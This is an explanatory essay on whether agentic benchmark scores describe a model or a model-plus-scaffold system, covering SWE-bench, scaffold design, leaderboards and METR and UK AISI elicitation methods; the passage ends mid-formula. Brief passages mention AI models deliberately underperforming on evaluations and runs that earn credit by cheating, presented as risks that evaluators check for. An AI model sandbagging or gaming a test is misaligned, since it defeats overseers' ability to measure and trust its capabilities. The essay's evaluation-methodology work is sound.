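# Do agentic benchmark scores measure a model or a whole agent system?

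## What goes into an agentic benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. AI developers and outside testers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress. Older benchmarks mostly graded a single reply to each question. An agentic benchmark sets tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program, where the model has to look things up, act, see what happened and act again.

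A language model cannot complete an agentic task alone, because it only produces output. Other software has to send it the task, carry out the commands it writes, return the results and end the run. This software is the scaffold, which many papers and companies call a harness. An agent system is one model running in one scaffold with stated settings. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), likewise defines an agent built on a language model as a model and its harness. A score, usually the percentage of tasks solved, comes from running the two together, although many tables print it beside the model's name alone.

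The word "harness" can be confusing because people also use it for the test runner, which is the software that sets up the tasks, launches the agent system and grades the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the test runner the "evaluation harness" and the scaffold the "agent harness", but not everyone makes this distinction. In the software for SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, the module named "harness" grades finished work and does not prompt the model, as SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* shows.

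### One coding task from start to finish

SWE-bench is a convenient example because its developers have documented every stage. They collected 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task comes from a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that addressed a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. OpenAI has since found design and contamination problems in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that humans checked, and concluded that it no longer meaningfully measures coding ability. Those problems affect how useful the scores are, but not how a run works.

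The scaffold in this example is SWE-agent, which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) described in enough detail to trace each decision. It solved 12.5% of SWE-bench with GPT-4 Turbo as the model, and later systems have scored far higher. In one of its published examples, the model adds a missing check to a 3,093-line file in SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

The test runner goes first. It starts a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, which holds the project's code as it stood before the human developers' fix. It also passes on the text of the GitHub issue. The contents of the container belong to the environment, and the benchmark's designers chose them. Harbor's *Task Structure*, which documents a test runner from the team behind the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, shows how many such choices there are. One settings file per task fixes the number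 of processors, the memory, whether the container has internet access and how many seconds the agent system may take. The time limit is part of the budget, meaning the limit on tokens, steps, time, money or attempts allowed per task. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

Next, the scaffold builds the prompt. SWE-agent combines the issue with instructions, documentation for a small set of special commands and, optionally, a demonstration of how to use them. The prompt requires each response to contain a thought and an action.

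The model makes its first decisions at this point. It writes a command to search the project, then writes another to open a file it picks from the results. The model decides which file to suspect and how to repair it, and most readers probably have these decisions in mind when they credit a model with a score. But the model can only propose commands, and "a proposal is not an executed action", as Guo and colleagues write. It also has to choose from the commands that the scaffold offers.

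The scaffold turns the model's proposal into an action or rejects it. If SWE-agent cannot read the reply as a valid command, it returns an error message and asks again until the reply is valid. In the SymPy example, the model proposes to replace lines 404 to 407. SWE-agent checks the edit with a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code. If the edit is invalid, SWE-agent discards it and asks the model to try again. With a bare command line, an invalid edit could stay in the file until the model noticed it. Once a command runs, its effect depends on the environment, such as what is in the files, which programs the container has, and whether a test passes.

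Then the scaffold trims the output. SWE-agent shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time. If a search finds more than 50 matches, it lists none of them and suggests narrowing the query. It also shortens every result except the last five to a single line, so the model can no longer see a passage it read ten steps ago unless it opens the file again. These are also scaffold decisions, and they determine what information the model has when it chooses its next command.

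The loop often ends when the model submits its work. In the simpler scaffold that *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes, the model does this by running a command whose output starts with a set phrase. Otherwise, the run ends when it exceeds its budget, and the scaffold determines what happens to unfinished work. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task, and when a run went over, SWE-agent submitted whatever edits existed.

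Finally, the test runner applies the patch (the code changes) and runs tests that the agent system did not have. These include tests that failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it. The patch has to make them pass without breaking tests that already worked. The runner uses the same tests whether the model ended the run itself or the $4 limit cut it off. The *Evaluation Guide* lists separate counts for empty patches, runs that produced no result, and failures that could come from either the environment or the patch. The headline percentage counts only the tasks solved, so it does not distinguish between these cases.

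### The six functions of a scaffold

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, sort what a scaffold does into six functions. All six appear in the SymPy run.

| Function | What the scaffold does | In the SymPy run |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Converts raw feedback into something the model can use | Shows up to 100 numbered lines of the file |
| Context | Selects and formats instructions, history, tool descriptions and memory | Adds command documentation; shortens older results |
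| Control | Coordinates replies, retries, delegation and stopping | Asks again after an unreadable reply |
| Act | Maps the model's proposal to an operation | Turns the edit request into a change to lines 404–407 |
| Update | Stores memory and files from one step to the next | Keeps the record of commands and results |
| Govern | Enforces permissions, budgets and checks, and hands over the result | Discards invalid edits; submits existing work at $4 |

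Their notation makes the dependence exact. At step t, the environment produces a raw signal xₜ, such as the full output of a command. The scaffold holds a memory μₜ and converts the signal into an observation, oₜ = Observe(xₜ, μₜ). It then builds the context cₜ from the task's goal g, the observations so far and the memory. The model samples a proposal yₜ from a probability distribution that depends only on cₜ. The scaffold converts yₜ into zero or more actions, the environment changes, and step t + 1 begins. The model has access to the environment only through cₜ, so if the scaffold leaves out the decisive line of an error message, even a very capable model will not see it.

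Widely used scaffolds implement these functions differently. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared how four of them recover when a model's reply contains no usable action. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold, retries after malformed output. Pi CLI restarts only after one particular type of error. OpenCode has no external fallback, and DeepAgents makes a final pass to wrap up the work. A model that occasionally garbles a command may therefore be able to retry in one of these scaffolds but fail the task in another.

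In this scheme, the environment and the success criteria are outside the scaffold, and the budget is partly inside it. Enforcing a limit falls under "govern", but the benchmark or whoever runs the test usually sets the limit. The same scaffold can run under a tight or loose limit, so it makes sense to give the budget its own symbol.

### Writing the score as B(M, H, b)

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write a benchmark score as B(M, H), the result of model M in harness H. With the budget b added, it becomes B(M, H, b). The letter B stands for everything that the benchmark itself fixes: the tasks, the environments and the grading. If p₁ is the chance that this agent system solves the first task within the budget, p₂ the chance for the second task, and so on up to pₙ, then

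B(M, H, b) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

A reported score is an estimate of this average, because the same agent system can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt they picked. A lead of two or three points can therefore be noise even when M, H and b are reported.

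Often they are not. Suppose a table prints one score for model M₁ and a lower one for model M₂, and suppose the testers ran M₁ in scaffold H₁ with budget b₁, and M₂ in scaffold H₂ with budget b₂. The gap between the printed numbers is the sum of three differences:

- B(M₁, H₁, b₁) − B(M₂, H₁, b₁), the gap between the models in the same scaffold with the same budget;
- B(M₂, H₁, b₁) − B(M₂, H₂, b₁), the effect of the scaffold on M₂;
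- B(M₂, H₂, b₁) − B(M₂, H₂, b₂), the effect of the budget on M₂.

A reader who sees only the two model names will tend to attribute the whole gap to the models. To compare the models themselves, the reader needs a score for M₂ in H₁, which may not exist. Even that comparison would apply only to H₁. In H₂ the gap could be wider or narrower, or M₂ could score higher. This confusion does occur in practice. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, 45.9% in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, and a table without a scaffold column would list both under the same model name.

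Budgets need the same care, because the same spending limit can constrain one model more than another. The SWE-agent experiments used a $4 cap for both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. On the full benchmark, the average solved task cost $1.59 with GPT-4 Turbo and $2.59 with Claude 3 Opus, which left Claude 3 Opus less room before reaching the cap.

Submission formats can omit details of the system that produced a score. The file that people submit to SWE-bench's grading software has three fields for each task: the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch. It has no field for the scaffold or the budget, and the example in the guide gives "gpt-4" as the model's name. A Harbor run lists the model and the scaffold separately, although Harbor calls the scaffold an "agent". Those two entries still don't fully describe the system. Terminus-2, Harbor's reference scaffold, has settings for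 the number of turns, when to summarize earlier work and how much randomness to allow in the model's replies. Its default limit is a million turns, so the time allowed for the task is likely to end a run first.

### Why multiple-choice tests raise the problem less

On a multiple-choice test, the loop runs only once. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The software around the model inserts each question into a template, sends it once and extracts the chosen letter from the reply. It has no commands to run, no output to trim and no earlier steps to track, so the effects of an awkward design choice cannot compound across steps.

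Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and randomness settings, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. GPQA Diamond has too few questions for that spread to be statistically significant, and repeated runs of an identical setup varied about as much. Epoch AI says the choice of scaffold has the biggest effect on overall performance in agentic tests.

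Prompts and budget can still affect the score on such a test. Epoch AI notes that prompts made more difference to older models. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA Diamond properly, but some companies that host it allow fewer. Still, B(M, H, b) is usually close to a function of M alone, so reporting only the model's name does little harm.

### Three readings of one number

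Zhang, Xu and colleagues identify three ways people use an agentic score. Researchers comparing results across papers treat it as a property of the model. Observers asking how far the field has come on a benchmark treat the top score as the state of the art. Companies deciding what to deploy treat the score as the performance of a product, including the scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues think only this last use is well defined for today's scores, but not everyone agrees.

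SWE-bench has served more than one of these purposes. Its original leaderboard ranks systems with any scaffold. Its developers say they were at first interested mainly in the language models, and they later added a leaderboard, SWE-bench Bash Only, where every model runs in the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent.

How testers should run and report a benchmark depends on what the score is meant to describe. If it describes the model, they should run every model in a common scaffold H₀ and compare B(M, H₀, b) across models. If it describes the state of the art, they should report each model in its best-known scaffold, meaning the one with the largest B(M, H, b) among those tried so far. If it describes the agent system, they should credit the model and scaffold together and state the budget under which they ran.

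## The case for testing every model in the same scaffold

On this view, a score can describe a model if testers hold everything else fixed. When every model runs in a common scaffold H₀ with the same budget, the scaffold and budget terms cancel in the difference between any two scores, leaving only the difference between the models. SWE-bench is a good main case because its developers have tried both approaches and explained their choices.

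### SWE-bench's two settings

The top systems on SWE-bench's original leaderboard include simple loops around a model, systems that retrieve relevant documents first, and systems that make several attempts and review them. The benchmark's developers consider all of these legitimate ways to fix a GitHub issue. But a reader cannot tell how much of a system's lead comes from its model and how much from, say, a good reviewing step.

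SWE-bench's developers added the bash-only setting to make models easier to compare. It runs models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using one published configuration of mini-SWE-agent. Visitors to the Verified leaderboard can use a menu to switch between a ranking of models in this setting and a ranking of whole systems. The bash-only results now appear by default, so most visitors will see the ranking of models first.

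### How mini-SWE-agent works

In mini-SWE-agent, the model's only tool is Bash, a shell program that runs typed commands. The scaffold sends the task, and the model replies with some reasoning and a command. The scaffold then runs the command, adds the output to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model, repeating the cycle. SWE-bench's *Mini SWE Agent* puts the core of this loop at about 100 lines of Python. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the full package at about 9,000 lines.

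The SymPy run described earlier would look quite different in this scaffold. Without SWE-agent's special commands, the model has to search with a standard command such as grep, print the lines it wants to read, and change them with a command such as sed. No linter checks the edit. The scaffold adds each step to the conversation without shortening older results. Every command runs as a separate process, so if the model moves to another folder in one command, the next command still starts from the original folder.

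mini-SWE-agent's developers say they heavily emphasized special tools in 2024, and that more capable models no longer need most of them. mini-SWE-agent reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro later reached 74% using it. Those figures show that a capable model can do well with very little help, but not how much the same model would gain from better tools.

The simplicity also makes the record of a run the same as the list of messages the model received, so testers can directly read what information the model had at, say, step 30.

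### Keeping the scaffold still

A common scaffold only works as a standard if its owners avoid tuning it for higher scores. Any tuning would have to use some models as test cases, and the scaffold could gradually come to suit those models better than others. SWE-bench's developers say that they do not aim to tune the setup "to reach higher and higher scores". They limit themselves to general fixes and clarifications of the prompt.

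Even so, the scaffold has changed. In the 1.x releases, mini-SWE-agent extracted the command from the text of the model's reply. In the 2.x releases, the model issues commands through tool calling, a structured format that many model providers support directly. The 1.x runs also set temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, to zero wherever a model allowed it, while the 2.x runs leave it unset. The developers warn that results from 1.x and 2.x are not necessarily comparable, and the leaderboard lists the release number for each result.

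The warning makes sense even though the scaffold kept its name and basic design. A model that often garbles commands in free text might score higher after the change, while one with unreliable tool calling might score lower. When comparing models, 1.x and 2.x are best treated as separate scaffolds.

In February 2026 the SWE-bench team ran a new generation of models in the bash-only setting. Willison reports that Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 with 75.8% each and Claude Opus 4.6 with 75.6%. The gap between first and fourth place is six tasks out of 500, which is well within the variation between repeated runs. The testing company Vals AI ran the two Claude models in mini-SWE-agent on the same benchmark and got the opposite order, with 78.2% for Opus 4.6 and 76.4% for Opus 4.5. Using a common scaffold removes one source of differences, but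 chance and model settings can still decide a close ranking.

### The identification argument

In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the general case for testing every model in the same scaffold. They describe the difficulty with current scores as an identification problem. When two models get different scores in different scaffolds, the gap may reflect capability, how well each model suits its scaffold, changes in the environment or the evaluator's conventions. Running more tasks measures the gap more precisely but does not show what causes it.

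They trace several ways in which this can happen:

- **Parsing.** A model writes a tool call with a stray comma. A strict scaffold counts it as a failure, while a permissive one repairs it and carries on.
- **Memory.** A long task outgrows the amount of text that the model can read at once. One scaffold drops the oldest messages and another retrieves the relevant ones, so the same model may fail in the first and succeed in the second.
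- **Prompts.** The standard prompt of one tool-use benchmark, BFCL, has about 200 words and only fixes the output format. The general-purpose scaffold smolagents has about 2,000 words, with worked examples and instructions for planning.
- **Access.** One provider's content filter blocks a request that another provider accepts. In the results, this looks the same as a failure by the model.

Zhu and colleagues propose standardizing how the scaffold builds prompts, stores history and reads tool calls, so that these are the same for every model and every benchmark. A benchmark's designers would still choose the tasks, tools and environment. Zhu and colleagues suggest smolagents as the reference scaffold, and point out that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has already run several benchmarks in a scaffold built on it. They also want numbered releases, with no direct comparison of scores from different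 releases, much as SWE-bench does with mini-SWE-agent.

Zhu and colleagues' proposal applies only to evaluating models. Companies could still change the prompts, tools and memory of products such as Claude Code and Codex. Buyers would still need to know which product works best, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a separate question. They compare the controlled test to a wind tunnel, which doesn't reproduce a real flight but keeps the air's density, temperature and speed constant so that engineers can compare two wing shapes.

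They also reject using a product as the common scaffold. A company designs its product around its own model and often trains the model to work well in it. Testing a competitor's model in that product would mainly measure how well the competitor's model works in software designed for another one.

I think the argument against mixing scaffolds is sound, but it does not tell testers which scaffold to choose.

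The SWE-bench team picked a scaffold with almost no features, while smolagents has detailed planning instructions. Zhu and colleagues say the choice of scaffold only has to be public and the same for every model. But smolagents uses native tool calling for models that support it and reads commands from text for those that don't, so two models can run in the same scaffold and still issue commands in different ways.

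### Why Claw-Eval does not use a product

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning beyond coding, with 300 tasks that include office workflows, video analysis and professional consultations with a simulated user. Two similar benchmarks, PinchBench and WildClawBench, tie the test to a full scaffold stack. Ye and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to attribute the results to the model. They wrote their own scaffold instead, with no prompts, code paths or retry rules specific to one model.

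The scaffold's design draws on Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent product, so it might suit Claude models best. Ye and colleagues report that they checked for this and found that it does not favor any model family.

A second check concerned the consultation tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.6 plays both the simulated user and the judge. Three of the models were rerun with GPT-5.4 in both roles, and then with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 came first every time, by 2.6 points with Claude in those roles, 2.6 with GPT-5.4 and 5.3 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so there was no sign that it benefited from a judge of its own family. The scaffold stayed the same throughout, so the check provides little evidence about the scaffold's effect on scores.

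Claw-Eval also shows why a common scaffold needs a stated reasoning budget. Ye and colleagues ran each model at its highest reasoning setting, and in the main results GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 4 points in the rate of solving a task on all three attempts. On the general tasks, moving from a low to a high setting raised this rate by 23.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro but by at most 3.7 for GPT-5.4. At the low setting, GPT-5.4's lead in the same scaffold would have been more than 20 points.

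### Matching the scaffold to the purpose

An Epoch AI newsletter says a standardized scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough to compare models, but testers need leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the most advanced systems can do. It warns against customizing the scaffold for each model in a comparison, because testers may end up adjusting the scaffold until the score rises.

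Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a fairly simple prompt, close to the one in the bash-only setting, while its *terminal bench* reports results for combinations of a model and a scaffold because the scaffold can make such a difference. The latter adds that some of these scaffolds set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that an evaluator cannot correct. This is a practical argument for a common scaffold, since testers cannot hold reasoning effort fixed if a scaffold changes it during the run.

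### How other leaderboards fix the scaffold

Vals AI uses mini-SWE-agent for coding tasks and Terminus 2 for command-line tasks. Its *SWE-bench Verified* explains that giving every model only bash makes success depend on the model rather than the scaffold. On that leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% by September 2026, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are close to the maximum.

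Like mini-SWE-agent, Terminus 2 gives the model a command line and no specialized tools. The model has to reply in JSON, a structured text format, and if the reply is invalid, the scaffold sends a warning and asks again. On October 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* with 87.6%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 87.3%. Four months earlier, the best score in the same scaffold on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* was GPT-5.5's 73.2%. The tasks changed slightly between versions, so the difference between these scores is not an exact measure of progress.

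Vals AI has since moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to indicate whether old results remain valid. If the first digit changes, testers must rerun the models, for example because the tasks or computing resources changed. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the old runs, and if the third changes, they can keep the old scores. Version 4.0 gives every task a time limit of eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never reach, so the limit is much less likely to decide a ranking. In Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%.

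The leaderboard for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark from the company Scale AI, appears to mix results from two scaffolds. The text of Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes running the models in SWE-agent and gives top scores of about 23%. But the current table has Muse Spark 1.1 in first place with 61.5%, GPT-5.4 second with 59.1% and the original Muse Spark third with 55.0%. According to a note below the table, the top five models, marked with an asterisk, ran in mini-SWE-agent. The rows without an asterisk, including Claude Opus 4.5 in sixth place, appear to be SWE-agent results.

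The scaffold changes from mini-SWE-agent to SWE-agent between fifth and sixth place. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 46.1% in mini-SWE-agent, ranks just above Claude Opus 4.5, with 45.9% in SWE-agent. When Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* introduced mini-SWE-agent as an option, it described the two scaffolds' results as comparable for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is useful evidence, but it does not show that the change was harmless for every model. The top models are also newer, so the table cannot separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the models themselves.

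Scale Labs also produced some older results with a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, while the others had no cost cap and up to 250 turns. The table shows the restricted results in gray.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, uses a different common scaffold for the same benchmark. It runs all models in Terminus 2, and *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives fairness as the reason. Readers can validly compare models within either organization's table, but if they compare one model's score from Scale Labs with another's from CAIS, they are also comparing different scaffolds.

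### A ranking under one scaffold

The obvious objection is that a common scaffold only produces a ranking for that scaffold. With the budget fixed, a score can be split into four parts:

B(M, H, b) = a + m(M) + h(H) + i(M, H).

Here a is the overall average, m(M) is the model's general advantage, h(H) is the scaffold's general advantage, and i(M, H) is the interaction, the part that depends on the pairing. If two models run in H₀, the gap between them is

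m(M₁) − m(M₂) + i(M₁, H₀) − i(M₂, H₀).

Using a common scaffold cancels out the scaffold's general advantage, as its defenders intend, but not its interaction with each model. If H₀ happens to suit M₁ better than M₂, the gap between their scores includes that advantage, and running more tasks in H₀ will never reveal it. The wind tunnel has the same limitation when wings are tested at only one speed, because one wing can have less drag than another at low speed and more at high speed.

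Defenders of a shared scaffold reply that a minimal one contributes least to the result, because it has no elaborate planning instructions or special editor that might happen to match one model's training. Vals AI accepts that a given model may have a better scaffold, but says it aims to provide a framework that is fair to all models.

Some leaderboards include results from both common and native scaffolds, which allows a rough check of this reply. The third pair of rows below comes from the Terminal-Bench team's leaderboard.

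| Leaderboard | Model | Common scaffold | Native scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 85.8% |
| Vals AI, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| Vals AI, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| Vals AI, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, version 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| Terminal-Bench, version 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% |

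In Vals AI's tests, both models scored higher in the minimal scaffold than in their developers' own products, but on the Terminal-Bench team's leaderboard, the native scaffolds scored higher. So a minimal scaffold does not always lower a model's score, but it sometimes may.

Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank. In Vals AI's Terminal-Bench results, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.5 points in Terminus 2 but trails it by 12.4 points when each runs in its native scaffold. On the Terminal-Bench team's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 but trails it by 0.3 points in native scaffolds. The second reversal could easily be due to chance, since the margins of error are about two points.

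A simple public scaffold also seems easier for two organizations to run in the same way. In the table, Vals AI's and the Terminal-Bench team's scores for GPT-5.5 differ by less than 2 points in Terminus 2 but by 26 points in Codex. Similarly, their scores for Claude Fable 5 in Terminus 2 are almost identical (Vals AI has it at 80.5%), but their scores for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code differ by 9 points. This is a handful of results, and a mistake in one set of runs could explain the largest gap, but the pattern fits Epoch AI's observation that products can adjust settings outside the tester's control.

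Even a minimal scaffold can still favor some models. Vals AI notes that models that do well in its bash-only tests tend to be good with bash and standard command-line tools. A model that writes excellent code but handles the command line clumsily will score lower there than it would with a good editor. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the tester wants to measure command-line skill.

Zhu and colleagues compare a controlled evaluation to a written exam and argue that a candidate who fails the exam is unlikely to succeed in practice. They make this point about artificial environments, and it is harder to defend for scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on SWE-Bench Pro in Claude Code than in a standardized scaffold, so it probably failed some tasks there that it could solve in Claude Code. The lower score could mislead someone who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all.

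## The case for reporting the best scaffold known

A second view is that testers should try hard to get the best performance from each model, then report its score in the best scaffold known for it, even if scaffolds differ between models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds using results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, recommend this for leaderboards that aim to show maximum capability. Getting the best performance from a model is called elicitation, and it covers prompts, tools, scaffolds and further training.

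### Who needs the higher number

Safety evaluators have to estimate what a determined person, who will try more than one scaffold, could do with a model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for this work, in which testers stand in for a user who tries to scaffold a model for a dangerous task or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples). If the testers use a weak scaffold, they may clear a model that someone else can make dangerous with a better scaffold.

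METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives three reasons for measuring a model after some enhancement. First, other people may be able to modify the model, because the developer releases it openly, a thief steals it or an employee has access to it. Second, even if nobody can modify it, many users will try different prompts and tools, and it is hard to predict how well the best of them will do. Third, the developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the evaluation while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to do successfully if evaluators actively work to raise the score.

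Forecasters also have reason to want scores from the best scaffold known. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The institute also sees elicitation experiments as a possible low-cost way to forecast future capabilities. *The Elicitation Game* adds that people have sometimes brought out hidden capabilities long after a model's release, so a score from release day can become too low even though the model hasn't changed.

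Ordinary users also tend to switch away from weak scaffolds. In the strongest cases Gundlach and colleagues found, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, and few companies would ignore a saving like that. But this motive supports a narrower rule than the safety motive does, because users can only switch to scaffolds that are available and suit their work, and the top score may come from one built for a single benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues recommend measuring typical performance in the scaffold that people will use.

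### METR's method, step by step

In March 2024 METR published guidelines for eliciting a model's capabilities before scoring the model. They are meant to help evaluators estimate what a moderate amount of further work could achieve, without doing all of that work first. The evaluator needs a development set of tasks to experiment on and a separate test set for the final score.

The first step is basic elicitation. The evaluator fine-tunes the model to at least follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent, and runs it in the best available scaffold. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line and see its output, and handle tasks too long for its context. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the one that performs best. The model should also be at least as good as its predecessors at basics such as formatting a tool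 call.

Next, the evaluator runs the development tasks, studies the remaining failures and judges which ones modest further work would fix. METR sorts the failures into three types.

| Type | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold accidentally cuts off the task instructions | Fix or patch every one | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count the run as a success |
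| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to improve it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Improve the training or scaffold, or decide to patch it | Patch it if that was the decision; otherwise leave it |

A failure is spurious if a bug fix, a little training or a small change to the scaffold would remove it, and the same fix would work on almost any other set of tasks. An attentive non-expert should be able to spot it, and the error usually goes in the same direction each time. For example, a model might always assume that a task is easier than it is. A tradeoff also has an easy fix, but the fix may cause trouble elsewhere. Telling the model to check less would save tokens on one task but let mistakes through on another.

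If a browsing tool fails to display part of one web page that a task requires, METR does not treat the failure as a bug, because writing special code for that page would fit the scaffold to the task.

The evaluator repeats this step until they have covered every major type of failure and no spurious failures remain. If new types keep appearing, addressing the five most important causes is enough.

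Last, the evaluator corrects failures on the test set, but only as the table allows. Since some failed runs can count as successes, the final score may not equal B(M, H, b) for any existing scaffold. It estimates what the model would score in a scaffold that someone could build with modest further work. A leaderboard that reports the best scaffold known is stricter in this respect, because a real scaffold must have produced the score.

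All of this leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement, so METR adds several checks:

- An outside reviewer can read the test transcripts and confirm that each remaining failure has a valid explanation.
- A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluator has tuned the system too closely to the development tasks.
- If excluding or repeating runs lowers the total score significantly, someone may be gaming the evaluation to make the model look weak.
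- The evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so.

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, or confirmed that the types of failure behave as expected. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. The result could underestimate the model if the evaluator mistakes an easily fixed failure for a real limitation, or overestimate it if the evaluator dismisses a real limitation as spurious.

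### What evaluators do now

METR still separates development from testing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates, in 2026, the length of task that a model can complete 50% of the time, with length measured in human working time. Staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and make any changes needed to deal with spurious failures. The candidates include Claude Code, Codex and the simpler ReAct and Triframe. Staff then run each task in a larger test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they look for runs that earned credit by cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

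Choosing a scaffold for each model has sometimes led to similar scaffolds. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says that most models in METR's original analysis used the same scaffold, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither product outperformed METR's default scaffolds.

Under UK AISI's 2025 protocol, researchers also set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test data out of the tuning. They report failed experiments as well as successful ones, so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. UK AISI also considers who might misuse the model, since people differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A lone novice may be unable to run a multi-agent system that a well-funded group could, so the best scaffold for assessing one threat may be wrong for another.

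The institute also analysed transcripts to catch problems that would undermine claims about what models can do. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives shared advice from government evaluators in ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US and the EU. It separates how a model produces its output from how evaluators grade it. It says grading should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the goal is to find a model's best performance, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it could do with a good one. The advice formally excludes agentic evaluations, although it says that many of the practices apply to them. For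 agents, it refers readers to other documents, including the US draft NIST AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as voluntary guidance for evaluating both language models and agent systems.

The European Union has gone further and written elicitation into its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most advanced models. The underlying legal rules took effect in August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement.

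The text of the chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They have to minimize the risk of underestimating a model, and also the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Scaffolding is one of the things they can adapt for this purpose, along with tools, computing power, prompts and fine-tuning. Two further requirements bear directly on the choice of scaffold:

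- The testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study.
- They must match the expected use of the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or access to tools.

These requirements can call for different scaffolds, since a criminal group's custom software may be very different from the product most customers use. A single score cannot show how a model performs with both scaffolds.

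Under the Code, evaluation teams also need enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the results, and enough computing power for long runs and reruns. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing most of the risks it covers. It does not cover how signatories should rank their models against competitors'.

### Rules for a fair best-of-several comparison

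A ranking needs stricter rules than an assessment of one model. Suppose testers have a list of candidate scaffolds. For each model M, they find the scaffold Ĥ(M) with the highest score on the development tasks, and then report

B_test(M, Ĥ(M), b),

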